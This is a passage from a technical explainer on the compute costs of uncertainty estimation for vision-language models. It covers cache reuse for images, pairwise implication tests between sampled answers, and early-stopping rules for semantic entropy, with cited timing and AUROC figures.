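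A noisy copy of a photograph has a different fingerprint from the original, so the program can't reuse the stored results for the image or for anything after it. Testers can reword a question with much less computation if they put the unchanged image first, because only the question's tokens are new. If the question comes first, rewording it also changes the fingerprints of the image blocks, so the program has to process the image again.

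Caching can also return the wrong results. According to Red Hat's *vllm v1 accelerating multimodal inference large language models* (2025), the previous version of vLLM identified stored results by their tokens alone. Every image had the same placeholder token, so a request could receive the results for a different image. With a cache like that, ten noisy copies of an image could all get the results for the first copy, making the answers look far more consistent than they should.

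The measured savings vary a lot. *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (2026) gives the average time to process prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | New prompt | Exact repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 138 ms | 51 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 323 ms | 117 ms |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 118 ms | 62 ms |

An exact repeat still takes between 36% and 52% of the full time, so a tester who sends each sample as a separate request still spends time on the prompt with every repeat. If each repeat in the short-answer example took 37% of the 0.15 seconds, repeated sampling would take 1.4 seconds instead of 0.8. That is still less than half the time the changed images take.

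The same system can also reuse part of the stored results when a new image only approximately matches an old one. This might reduce the computation needed for noisy copies, but it could also carry over results from the original image and remove some of the variation the test is meant to measure.

Savings are larger on slower hardware. In *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026), reusing stored results cut the time to answer another question about the same image from 21.7 seconds to less than one second. At those speeds, an original answer and ten repeats would take about half a minute, while ten changed images would bring the total to about four minutes. In *VLCache*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that the first token of an answer arrives 1.2 to 16 times sooner when an image recurs.

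A large service may run the same model on many machines, and a repeated request saves time only if it reaches a machine that holds the stored results. NVIDIA's *Multimodal KV Routing* describes software that therefore sends requests with the same image to the same machine.

### Rewording and comparing answers

A method that rewords the question also has to generate the new wordings. If one rewording takes time *R*, VL-Uncertainty adds *NR* to the total time, because it rewords the question once for each of the *N* changed images. *R* is usually small, because a language model with 3 billion parameters writes one sentence and doesn't need the image. A clinic that asks "Is there a pneumothorax?" about every X-ray could generate the rewordings once and reuse them. This wouldn't work for Khan and Fu's method, whose questions depend on the image and the original answer.

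The program then has to determine which answers mean the same thing. Each pair needs an implication test in both directions, so comparing all *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs takes *N*(*N* − 1) tests.

| Answers | Pairs | Implication tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 |

Doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the number of tests. For ten answers, Huy and colleagues measured 0.24 seconds for their scoring rule, 0.34 for semantic entropy and 0.21 for SNNE. They call this negligible compared with the sampling, which is true when a model takes several seconds to write its answers. In the short-answer example, though, 0.34 seconds would add over 40% to the time that repeated sampling takes.

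Their implication model, DeBERTa, is small. Seifi and colleagues instead used a language model with 7 billion parameters, and their compute figures leave out its calls, which can number up to 90 per question. If 90 calls ran one after another at 0.02 seconds each, judging the answers would take 1.8 seconds, longer than generating them.

A program can avoid many of these tests. Seifi and colleagues merge identical answers without a test, and on multiple-choice questions they group answers by the option chosen. A program can also compare each new answer with just one member of each existing cluster. When ten differently worded answers all mean the same thing, this takes 18 tests instead of 90. Kernel language entropy still needs all 90 because it uses the similarity between every pair of answers.

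### Stopping when the answers agree

VL-Uncertainty could sometimes stop sampling early without changing the result. With entropy in base 2 and a threshold of 1, it flags an answer when five new answers have at least three meanings. If the first four agree, the fifth can add only one more meaning, so the program could accept the answer without generating the fifth. If the first three all differ in meaning, it could flag the answer without generating the last two.

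Stopping any sooner risks giving a perfect score to an answer the model gives inconsistently. Suppose a program plans to draw ten answers but stops if the first three agree. In the earlier example with two possible answers, it would draw an average of 4.9 answers when the model gives one of them 90% of the time, and 8.0 when that share is 60%. But in the 60% case, the first three answers would agree and get a perfect score 28% of the time, whereas all ten would agree less than 1% of the time.

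*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gives a more careful rule for when to stop sampling. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the semantic entropy and of how uncertain that estimate is. It stops once the uncertainty falls below a chosen limit. (The paper prints the inequality in this rule the wrong way round.) On text-only models, the method needed 59% as many samples as standard semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC.

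The method needs fewer samples partly because it uses the model's own probabilities. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, its meaning must have at least that probability, so the entropy is low and more samples would add little. Ciosek and colleagues also compared the methods at fixed numbers of samples. The figures below are averages over three models and four datasets.

| AUROC | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
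|---|---|---|
| Two samples | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| Five samples | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The Bayesian estimate with two samples does nearly as well as discrete semantic entropy with five. It needs the probability of each complete answer, which some commercial systems don't provide, and a small set of example questions (200 per dataset in the experiments) to learn how many meanings to expect. It also stops sampling soonest when the model is confident, even if the answer is wrong.

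This rule would need some adjusting for changed images. The model gives the same answer a different probability on each noisy copy, so a probability of 0.95 on one copy is weak evidence about the others. The order of the changes also matters. VL-Uncertainty's blur gets stronger from the first copy to the fifth, so a program that stopped because the first two answers matched would have tried only the two weakest blurs. Shuffling the copies, or starting with the strongest blur, would avoid this.

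Other methods adjust the number of samples for text reasoning. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) describes Certaindex, which tracks how stable the answers are as they come in, and CaTS, which trains the model to estimate its own consistency. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) predicts the entropy from the model's internal representation of the question before drawing any answers, then allows between one and *N* samples.

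Researchers who test these methods on whole benchmarks can cut more trials. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that stopping repeats of benchmark items once the estimates were precise enough removed 57–97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. Someone checking a single answer can't expect as large a reduction, because there are no other items to pool.

Early stopping can also make a user wait longer. A server can generate ten answers at the same time, but a program that decides after each answer whether to stop has to generate them one by one. If the program instead generates three answers together, and the other seven together only if the first three disagree, the user waits for at most two rounds.
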